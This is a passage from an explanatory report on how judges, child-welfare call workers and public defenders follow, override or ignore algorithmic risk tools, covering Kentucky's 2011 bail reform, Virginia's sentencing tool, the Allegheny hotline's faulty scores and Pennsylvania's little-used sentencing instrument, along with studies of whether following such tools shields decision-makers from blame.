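The study includes some of the most direct evidence from working courts on how judges react to a visible failure. Judges sometimes hear the case of a person arrested for homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Such an arrest is shocking, but so rare that a judge can learn almost nothing from it about the next defendant.

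Judges nevertheless became stricter. Over the four shifts after the first such case, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. The fall was largest in the second shift, and by the fourth the rate had returned to its usual level. The fall came mainly from defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, as judges became 5.2 points more likely to override that advice. Non-white defendants were 10 points less likely to be released, while the change for white defendants was under 1 point and could have been due to chance.

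The judge's quick return to normal suggests that the crime was on her mind for only a few shifts. If she had learned something lasting about risk, she would have stayed stricter. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not fall among high-skill judges, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

This resembles the reaction in the betting experiments, where people abandoned a model after seeing it err, but here the tool may have correctly recommended detaining the person who went on to commit the crime. The judges had seen a release end badly, and they responded by rejecting other recommendations to release, most of which were presumably sound.

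### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. One tool covered people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended those with low scores for alternatives to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac measured its influence by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

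Even so, judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people recommended for one. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although it should have fallen if the scores had helped judges lock up the right people.

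Much of the explanation lies in how judges treated the young. Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people receive high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac compared the tool's actual effect on young defendants with a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation:

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always followed the tool |
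|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Judges' overrides prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase in incarceration that the tool would have caused among young people. The overrides also removed much of the tool's ability to reduce crime, because judges would not act on one of its most important inputs.

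The results for race were less consistent. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the disparities grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores. Established sentencing principles support concern for youth, but none could justify this racial difference.

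Judges also appeared to rely on the scores less as the years passed. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that they did not find the tool useful. The study did not track what judges learned about the people they had sentenced, so the decline is not evidence that they were reacting to errors. They may have seen the tool fail, though, since reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own models explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

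Virginia's judges have given other reasons for departing from the advice. In a survey, strong majorities agreed that sentencing should consider the risk of reoffending but said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A sizeable minority were uncomfortable with the tool or its aims, and one judge compared consulting it to visiting a psychic. Some were not fully aware that the scores were available, and judges had received almost no training on them.

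Sentencing data from 2016 support the complaint about alternatives. The tool rated 46 per cent of eligible offenders as low risk, and 42 per cent of those received an alternative sentence. The share receiving alternatives varied widely between judges and areas, and was higher where more local treatment was available. A judge may therefore accept that a man is low risk and still send him to jail because no programme has a place for him. In the data, that decision looks the same as a rejection of the score. A shortage of places could explain low use of the tool, but it could explain a decline in use only if the shortage had worsened.

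### When judges want something other than less misconduct

Stevenson and Doleac argue that results like theirs weaken the case against judges in general. If judges are reluctant to jail young people, they will release many whom an algorithm rates as high risk, and a researcher who assumes judges care only about crime will count those releases as prediction errors. Earlier studies, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, may therefore have overestimated how often judges misjudge risk and how much a tool could improve their decisions. Part of the simulated fall in crime might require jailing more teenagers, which a court could knowingly decline to do.

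The objection has less force against the study of the 62 judges. The law in their city allows bail judges to consider facts about a defendant only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct, while a sentencing judge may also weigh blame and punishment. Bail judges might still have other aims, such as leniency towards the young, so Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with the tool within age groups, where such leniency should matter little. Even so, 84 per cent of judges did worse than the tool with defendants aged 25 or younger, and 90 per cent did worse with older ones. The results were similar within groups based on race, education and the seriousness of the charge.

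An even larger share of judges did worse than the tool when the analysis counted only violent arrests, so a willingness to accept more missed court dates in order to prevent violence does not explain the judges' poor performance in the main analysis. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, which suggests that the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality.

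The finding that most judges do worse than the tool at predicting misconduct therefore holds for the other aims that the researchers could test. A judge with an aim they could not test, such as keeping parents at home with their children, could still appear less skilled than she is. The finding that most judges do worse than chance is less secure, because the estimated share falls to 30 per cent among younger defendants, where mercy is the most likely motive.

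In Virginia, the tool as judges used it did not reduce reoffending, whatever their reasons for following or overriding it. Given this objection, however, the override rate is weak evidence about their skill, because a judge who overrode the tool in favour of a 19-year-old may have fully understood the risk and chosen leniency anyway.

Judges can have aims unrelated to the defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The tool was no more accurate in election season, so better predictions cannot explain the change. Advice can also make a decision less risky for the judge. This explanation fits what Albright found in *The Hidden Effects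 of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which studied Kentucky bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others.

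## Court records on recommendations as protection from blame

If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, people will ask why. If she followed an algorithm's recommendation, she can point to it, but if she overrode it, she has to explain why she thought she knew better. She may therefore be blamed less for an error if she followed the tool, which gives her a reason to follow its advice even if she thinks it no more accurate than her own judgement.

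Albright gives an example of each situation. In New York City, where the state had recently tried to reform bail, judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail decision was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

This kind of cover changes the release threshold without changing anyone's estimate of risk. The first judge in the shoplifting example thought a bad release twice as costly as a needless detention, so she detained anyone whose risk was above one third. Suppose that advice to release halves what a bad release costs her, because others share the blame. The two errors then cost her the same, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Suppose also that advice to detain doubles the cost of a bad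 release:

| Advice to the judge | Cost to her of a bad release (needless detention = 1) | She detains if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 50% |
| None | 2 | 33% |
| Detain | 4 | 20% |

At New Mexico's rate of 34 per cent, advice to release the suspect would lead the judge to reverse her narrow decision to detain. She follows the tool's recommendation for any defendant whose risk is between 20 and 50 per cent, however little she trusts the tool.

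### Kentucky's reform of 2011

To find out whether judges behave this way, a researcher needs to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Most courts introduce the two together, but Kentucky's judges already had the scores when the state added recommendations in June 2011.

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed each defendant in jail, then telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge heard about the person and the alleged offence and set bail in a few minutes. The officer could also mention a risk level from the state's own points-based tool. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reproduces the tool's 12 questions. A pending case added 7 points, far more than any other item. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard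 the risk level but not the points total.

Under these rules, the shoplifting suspect would get 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for his earlier misdemeanor conviction and 2 for the missed court date. With no other risk factors, his total of 11 would make him a moderate risk. If the officer could not verify that he had lived locally for a year, he would have 13 points and still be a moderate risk. If the officer also could not verify his means of support, he would have 14 points and be a high risk.

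Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463 to reduce the number of people in jail. From 8 June 2011, the law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls "lenient bail". It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be a couple of words such as "flight risk".

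The legislature recommended lenient bail in far more cases than judges had been granting it. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

### Two models of what a recommendation does

Albright compares two explanations of how judges might respond. Both assume that a judge cares about the damage each kind of mistake does to her reputation. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant commits misconduct on lenient bail, and let *d* be the chance that harsh bail (a demand for money, or outright detention) keeps the defendant in jail. If c_D is the cost to the judge of detaining someone and c_R the cost of misconduct after lenient bail, she chooses harsh bail when

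*p* × c_R > *d* × c_D

The model assumes that the judge faces no penalty if a defendant posts money bail and then offends, because her harshness will look justified. Unlike the main threshold formula used earlier, it includes a penalty for everyone she keeps in jail, even people who would have offended.

In the first model, a recommendation affects decisions only by giving the judge information about *p*. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels, and the recommendation followed mechanically from them, so it should have changed nothing. In the second model, a recommendation lowers c_R for judges who follow it. Harsh bail is then the better choice for them in fewer cases, so lenient bail should become more common wherever the recommendation applies.

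| | Low-risk and moderate-risk cases | High-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| If recommendations only inform predictions | No change in lenient bail | No change |
| If recommendations reduce the cost of a mistake | More lenient bail | No change |
| What happened | Up about 15 percentage points from 31% | Almost no change |

The last row comes from about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the tool's formula stayed the same. The 15-point rise is measured relative to the high-risk cases and is an increase of about 50 per cent. Albright left out offences for which, under the same law, police were to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because those cases might have disappeared from the courts after the reform.

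### Comparing cases across the cut-off and across time

Low-risk defendants differ from high-risk ones in many ways, so Albright also compared cases close to the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. After the reform, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it.

The recommendation is only one possible reason for this 12.7-point gap. Defendants just below the cut-off also had the label "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a prior felony conviction (about 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent just above). But both differences also existed before the reform, when nobody received a recommendation and the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap removes the effects of the label and the convictions and leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16 per cent received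 lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

That subtraction works only if judges were already using the risk levels before the reform made them compulsory. If some judges first heard the labels in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points could be a response to the labels. Albright checked this at the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not:

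| Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off | Before the reform | After the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower cut-off, the gap before the reform was 80 per cent as large as the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. The label's effect at the higher cut-off could then be at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. The label was new only in the remaining 20 per cent of cases, so it could account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent.

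Earlier accounts give a higher figure for these marginal cases. Albright's March 2024 abstract and McKay's article both put the increase at 50 per cent, and a later abstract by Albright put it at 40 per cent. In the 2025 version, 50 per cent is the unadjusted increase across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

The lower end of the range is uncertain because the data cover less than three months before the reform and the estimate of 80 per cent is rough. If judges had been using the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect.

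To avoid this problem, Albright looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, about 7 per cent of all cases. A judge on the telephone could tell at once that such a person was low risk, so hearing the official label would hardly have changed her prediction. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

If blame is the explanation, that result also implies that judges had been very cautious. Before the reform, about a third of the safest defendants did not get lenient bail. Suppose one of them had a 7 per cent chance of misconduct. By the simple threshold formula, a judge would detain that defendant only if she gave a bad release more than 13 times the weight of a needless detention. If she gave it 19 times the weight, her threshold would be 5 per cent. Halving the weight of a bad release would raise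 the threshold to 9.5 per cent and reverse her decision.

### Whether blame is the reason

Albright's results are hard to explain if recommendations only convey a prediction. They do not establish that judges were thinking about blame, which court records do not measure. Several other motives would also have led judges to set more lenient bail in exactly the cases where the recommendation applied. A judge might have believed that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, although a reason took only a few words.

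A judge might also have lowered her estimate of the risk when legislators recommended release, since "moderate" does not correspond to any stated probability and she could have taken it to mean fairly dangerous. This is less plausible for people with no risk factors, but it could explain part of the rise among those with 10 or 12 points.

Albright's wording has become broader. Albright wrote in the 2024 abstract that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover". The 2025 version refers to lower liability, and the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". A court could test the narrower explanation, that recommendations protect judges from blame, by giving some judges their recommendations in private and publishing those given to the others, since the protection should work only if other people know what the tool advised.

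Other research is consistent with the broad explanation but doesn't settle the narrow one. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which officials had miscalculated the sentences that guidelines recommended. Judges gave longer sentences when the mistaken recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. They may have been protecting themselves, or they may not have noticed the errors. Angelova and colleagues found that detentions spiked just before judicial elections. This is closer to direct evidence of self-protection, because an election changes the judge's exposure to criticism.

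### The change that faded

An earlier study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), found much less benefit from the same reform. It used data on more than one million Kentucky criminal cases to evaluate the 2011 law as a whole. Bail setting changed significantly, but pretrial release increased only slightly, and the changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased.

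The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem, because they measure different things. Albright counts the cases in which judges did not require money, while Stevenson found a small effect on how many people left jail. Many defendants with money bail pay it and go home. Suppose a reform moves 15 of every 100 defendants from money bail to lenient bail, and ten of those 15 would have paid. Lenient bail rises by 15 percentage points, but only five more of every 100 defendants are free.

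The two studies also cover different periods and cases. Albright's data end in June 2013. Her main figures average the two years after the reform, so they can be accurate even if the effect later wore off. She also excluded cases that the law's other provisions might have affected, whereas Stevenson evaluated those provisions together with the recommendations.

Even after the 50 per cent increase, judges still overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases where it applied, since adding 15 points to the earlier 31 per cent gives 46 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac, in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), report that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The society's own summary, *Roadblock to Reform*, blames the political pressure on judges who have to win and keep their seats. If that is right, the legislature did not give many of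 them enough protection from blame.

The blame model doesn't easily explain why the effect faded, because under that model a recommendation should protect judges from blame for as long as it stands. Judges may have learned that it did not protect them, since more people were released and more of them missed court or offended, giving each judge more chances to be criticised for a lenient decision. But habit would produce the same decline, and neither study traces what happened to a judge after a release went wrong.

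### Whom observers blame

Albright's second model assumes that people blame a judge less when she was following advice, or at least that judges expect them to. Experiments on experts who work with AI have tested part of this assumption.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with a human academic advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course. The advisor then corrected the mistake alone or asked an AI system to check the schedule, or an AI system monitoring the session flagged the problem automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

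Participants had less trust in an advisor who had made a mistake and were less willing to use that advisor again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. Trust in the advisor fell least when the AI monitored the session automatically, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with higher stakes. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients and to watch a technician scan a leg for blood clots. In the two experiments combined, an error by the human expert lowered all eight ratings of that expert. The expert's performance hardly affected trust in the AI and had no significant effect on trust in the human and the AI as a team.

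These results give reason to doubt that a tool's presence will absorb blame for a person's mistake, but they do not directly test Albright's model. The AI in both experiments was always right, so no participant saw an expert follow bad advice, which is when a judge would need protection from blame. The experiments are closer to the case of a judge who makes a mistake that the tool would have prevented. They also measured trust rather than blame, nobody was harmed, and the participants were the expert's clients, not voters reading about a crime. Each version had an average of fewer than 30 people, so either experiment could have missed a moderate shift in trust towards or away from the AI.

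Mock-jury studies come closer, because jurors must decide who is liable for a serious harm. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a study of a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible injury. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double reading of the scan than when there had been a single reading. In an earlier experiment with the same case, the same team found that participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the radiologist had agreed with the AI than when the two had disagreed. Albright's model assumes this pattern, but in medicine an independent fact (here, the bleed) shows who was right.

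Medical Xpress (2021) describes a study in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose, and whose patient then came to harm. Stremitzer, one of the researchers, explains in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that people had thought a physician's safest course was to reject unusual advice from an AI. The participants seemed to trust AI more than people had expected.

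A human adviser may protect a decision-maker from blame slightly more than an AI does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to behave selfishly or generously. The participants shifted a little more responsibility to the adviser when it was a person than when it was an AI, but the difference explained less than 0.5% of the variation in their answers. They did not punish someone less for following a person's advice than for following an AI's.

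It is also unclear whether blame would reach the people behind a tool. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews research in which participants who read about moral violations by AI systems attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The review also finds mixed results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In one study, when both drivers of a shared car made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less than the human, but another study found greater blame for automated drivers. Voters may blame Kentucky's legislature more readily than a programmer, because they know who passed the law.

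A tool's errors could reduce the protection it offers from blame. Scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges. The radiology team likewise found that participants' views of liability changed when they learned the AI's error rate. After a widely reported failure, a judge might therefore stop following a tool because citing its score no longer protects her from blame, even if she thinks the tool is as accurate as before.

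## Case reports of tools that erred or went unused

Court records show when officials went against a tool's advice, but seldom what they knew about the tool or why they ignored it. Reports on single agencies can provide some of this information. The three main cases below concern a child-welfare hotline that displayed wrong risk scores, public defenders who hardly used software built to help them, and Pennsylvania judges who ignored a sentencing tool.

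### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, anyone who suspects child abuse or neglect can call a county hotline. A call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate (screen in the report) or not (screen it out). The worker hears the caller's account and can search hundreds of items in county records on the family, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20.

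The tool predicts how likely the county is to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to report concerns about the child again. It scores both predictions on the 20-point scale, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the report is also labeled "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

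Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live searches of the database were wrongly returning zero for some of the facts the tool needed. Suppose a neighbour says that two young children are often alone at night, and the records list four earlier reports about the family. If the search returns zero for these, the tool treats the family as never reported before and might display a score of 12 instead of 19.

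Nobody could ethically show workers wrong scores on purpose, so the accident gave researchers a rare opportunity. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the county's records and compared these "assessed scores" with the ones on the workers' screens. An assessed score is correct only in that the tool would have produced it from the right inputs, so a family with an assessed score of 19 might still be safe. In most cases, the two scores were the same or close.

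If workers rely only on the displayed score, they will investigate families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the correct score is. If they also use other information well, they will investigate more of the families whose displayed score is too low and fewer of those whose displayed score is too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law, such as those of sexual abuse, as well as reports on families already under investigation and reports without a score. The remaining 11,802 reports date from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that includes 19 months before the county began using the tool.

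| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports, both before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| "Mandatory" by the correct score, before the tool arrived | 58% |
| "Mandatory" by the correct score, after it arrived | 71% |
| Displayed as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Displayed as "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | around 30% |

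The county investigated about the same share of reports as before, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. But more of the reports it investigated came from the top of the scale, and fewer from the bottom and middle. The workers therefore took the tool into account, but they still screened out a third of the reports labeled "mandatory".

When the label was wrong, workers screened out 43 per cent of families, although every one of these decisions needed a supervisor's approval. The other 57 per cent faced an investigation, though not always because of the label. If workers would otherwise have investigated these families at the general rate of 45 per cent, the mistake added about 12 investigations per 100 families. The true figure is probably lower, because families with a high displayed score tended to have a fairly high correct score too.

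Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to decisions except at the top of the scale. Workers may have thought it much worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate needlessly. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in the study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

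### What could have alerted the call workers

The workers could still find the correct information in the county's records. In the example of the two children, a worker who looked up the family would have found the four earlier reports that the tool had missed. The caller might also have mentioned something alarming. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it mattered that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They do not know whether people hired later, who had always had a score, would have done as well.

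The tool displayed only the score, without reasons or inputs. If it had listed "earlier reports: 0", a worker who compared the list with the records might have noticed the fault immediately. But workers might also have relied on the list instead of opening the records, and then they would have missed more. The experiments on explanations make this second possibility plausible.

Workers could have avoided many of the tool's mistakes without noticing them. A worker who listened to the caller and read the file but never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose displayed score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. Workers seem to have compensated for the wrong scores one family at a time while the cause went unreported.

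Workers screened in about the same share of families whose correct label was "mandatory" whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Yet before the tool arrived, workers had investigated only 58 per cent of such families, compared with 71 per cent afterwards. This is hard to explain, because if the displayed scores caused the increase, it should not have occurred among families with very low displayed scores. The tool may have made workers read all records more carefully, or there may have been too few families with very low scores to reveal a difference.

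Changes to the records as a case develops could also explain part of the workers' apparent success. For example, the county may name a different person as the suspected abuser. If investigations tend to add facts that raise a family's score, the families that workers chose to investigate will have higher recalculated scores than the scores shown on screen, and it will look as though the workers had spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did, but their comparisons don't separate the two effects.

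A false zero is a wrong entry that the worker can check the same day, unlike most errors in bail. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that people can reliably tell when a classifier has labelled a dog as a cat, but are much worse at judging which children are at risk or which defendants will come to court. The hotline is therefore good evidence that experienced staff can work around bad data, but weak evidence that they can recognise a bad forecast.

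De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether workers treated some groups differently. After the tool arrived, workers screened in a slightly smaller share of reports about black children and a slightly larger share of reports about white children. Workers did not appear to override the "mandatory" label more often for families in richer neighbourhoods.

### Sentence predictions that defenders rarely used

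A public defender is a lawyer whom the government pays to represent people who cannot afford one. Much of the job is plea bargaining, in which a client agrees to plead guilty, usually in exchange for a lighter charge or sentence. A defender who knows what similar clients have received can better judge whether an offer is good.

*Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the criminal defence lawyer's blog Simple Justice, quotes an email from David Abrams, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania Law School. Abrams was looking for a public defender's office to test a tool that he and Megan Stevenson planned to study. The tool estimated the range of likely outcomes for a client from facts such as the offence and criminal history. He thought it might be most useful to inexperienced defenders, and that it could help a defender show a sceptical client that an offer was good.

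*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave public defenders sentence-prediction software. In *Better Bargaining*, Zhao describes working as a student on what appears to be the same project, a year-long pilot in the Las Vegas public defender's office. The software used similar past cases to predict whether a client would be locked up for a felony and for how long, given the offence, the client's record and age, and the judge. The researchers randomly chose which attorneys and cases would have the predictions, and attorneys had to log in to a website to see them.

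Interest in the software had been strong beforehand, but use was so low that Abrams and colleagues could not measure its effect on sentences. If consulting the software shortened sentences by 10 per cent, but defenders consulted it in only one in 20 of the cases where they could, the average sentence across all those cases would be 0.5 per cent shorter than in the comparison group. Detecting this effect would take 400 times as many cases as if defenders had always used the software, because the number of cases required grows with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks. Comparing the few users with everyone else would not solve the problem, because defenders may log in mainly for their hardest cases.

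The trial by Abrams and colleagues provides no evidence on whether the software's sentence predictions would have helped defenders' clients. The researchers learned more from interviews and from a quiz in which defenders predicted sentences. The software's predictions were more accurate than the defenders'.

### Why a more accurate tool went unused

The most ordinary reason tools went unused was habit. Abrams and colleagues found that attorneys set a high bar for new technology, partly because they did not want to change how they worked and partly because they doubted it would help. Heavy caseloads make this reluctance understandable. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that some public defenders in Louisiana have as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves only a few hours for each.

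A defender can also doubt that a prediction is useful without doubting its accuracy. If a prosecutor offers 20 months, the defender expects 25 without the deal, and the software predicts 28, the offer is better by either estimate, so the time spent logging in did not affect the decision. The prediction would be useful only if it were below 20 months. A defender who has settled hundreds of similar cases may reasonably expect this to be rare, while a newcomer has more to gain from the software.

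According to Abrams and colleagues, some attorneys distrusted the software because it lacked some of the information they had, even if its predictions were still more accurate than their intuition. If the software is more accurate, it is sensible to start from its prediction and adjust for the missing facts. For example, a defender who sees a prediction of 30 months but knows that the main witness has left the state could reasonably expect a better deal for her client.

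Defenders who are less accurate than the software in the quiz might still be more accurate in their own cases. In a quiz, a defender has not met the client, examined the evidence or heard from the prosecutor, so she lacks most of her usual private information. Suppose the software misses the true sentence by an average of 9 months, and defenders miss it by 11 months in the quiz. With that same quiz result, defenders would be right to prefer their own estimates if they missed by an average of 7 months for clients they know, but wrong to if they missed by 10.

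Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust and use. Software that predicts sentences learns from past ones, so if judges have punished some groups more harshly, an accurate prediction will include that harshness. A defender who treats the prediction as fair may then advise a client to accept a worse deal than she would otherwise have fought for.

The post on Simple Justice raised a different objection ten years earlier. It argued that no defender could let researchers test an unproven tool on clients who might go to prison because of it, and that clients could not give informed consent when their own lawyer did not know whether the tool worked. Some readers replied that defenders would still use their own judgement, and that a lawyer's personal experience is a small sample too. The objection would bar a tool from use until it has a track record, which it can only acquire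 through use. The writer was an outsider who had not seen the tool, so the post is not evidence of why the defenders in the experiment avoided it.

None of the three main lessons that Abrams and colleagues draw concerns mistakes by the software. Defenders may have noticed some mistakes, and an early one could have added to their doubts about the benefits. But people who hardly open a tool have few chances to see it err, and they can't tell that a prediction was wrong until the court passes sentence. Unlike the participants in the betting experiments, most of these defenders cannot have stopped using the tool because they saw a long series of errors.

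Errors in newer software may be easier to spot. For *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) interviewed 17 defenders about AI, and they list hallucination, in which a language model invents facts or sources, among the common barriers to using it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* also lists poor quality as a barrier, along with cost, office norms and confidentiality. A defender can check a suspicious citation in a few minutes, but she has no way to look up whether a predicted sentence is correct. Both sets of interviews concern barriers to adoption and do not measure how defenders' use of a tool changed after it made a mistake.

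### A recommendation to find out more

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk tool to help judges identify people who could receive an alternative to prison. The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument reached the courts in July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and prior convictions to estimate the risk that a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Totals range from 0 to 18, and a defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, while one over 49 gets none.

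From 2017 to 2019, the Commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool, most of them strongly critical. Many warned that it would reinforce racial bias. In response, the Commission removed the most controversial parts. In the final version, judges see a small box on a form instead of the points. The box reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is advice to consider ordering a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background.

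For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and Commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The Commission's own figures support this, since judges ordered reports as often after the tool was introduced as before.

The tool can change a sentence only if the judge notices the box, orders a report she would not otherwise have ordered, and reads something in it that changes her mind. Suppose judges notice the box in one case in five, order a new report because of it in one in ten of those cases, and change the sentence after reading one in 20 of those reports. The tool would then affect one case in 1,000, however accurate its scores were.

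Pruss found that most judges knew little about the tool. Several asked her to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one, who did not believe that the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted the Commission's training, but it was not the only problem with training. One judge was attending an online course for judges in the background while talking to Pruss.

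None of the judges wanted to change when they ordered reports, although some ordered them for every trial case and others almost never did. Nearly half considered the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contain facts that a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer to arrive, and a low-risk defendant with a minor charge might spend that time in jail. A judge who ignored the box in such a case could have been trying to spare the defendant that wait.

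### Whether the Pennsylvania judges were averse to algorithms

About half of the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity. Others mentioned racial bias or thought an experienced judge would do better, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Pruss concludes that these familiar reasons for rejecting an algorithm were secondary. Judges usually began by calling the tool useless and raised such doubts only when she asked about other concerns.

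The order in which people mention their reasons is only a rough guide to what moved them, and they may find it easier to tell a stranger that a tool is useless than that it is threatening. Better evidence comes from four judges who strongly supported other risk tools. They had no general objection to algorithms, yet only one regularly consulted this tool. Some worked in counties where the pre-sentence reports already contained a more detailed risk assessment, which they preferred. More than half of the 15 judges wanted more information, such as how the tool calculated risk or which sentences reduce reoffending.

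Errors played little part in these complaints, although the tool had a known weakness. In 2019, Carnegie Mellon University researchers who reviewed the tool for the Commission found its high-risk category inaccurate and recommended dropping it or raising its cutoff. They also recommended dropping a separate scale for violent crime because it produced too many false positives. The Commission raised the cutoff and dropped the violence scale, so judges never saw what may have been the tool's worst mistakes. One judge did cite the finding about the high-risk category and worried that it could disadvantage minority groups.

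Judges could find hardly any errors in the remaining output, because a box that recommends more information contains no claim about the defendant that later events could contradict. The box also does not distinguish low risk from high. Removing the scores reduced the harm that a wrong score could do, but it also removed most of what a judge might have found useful.

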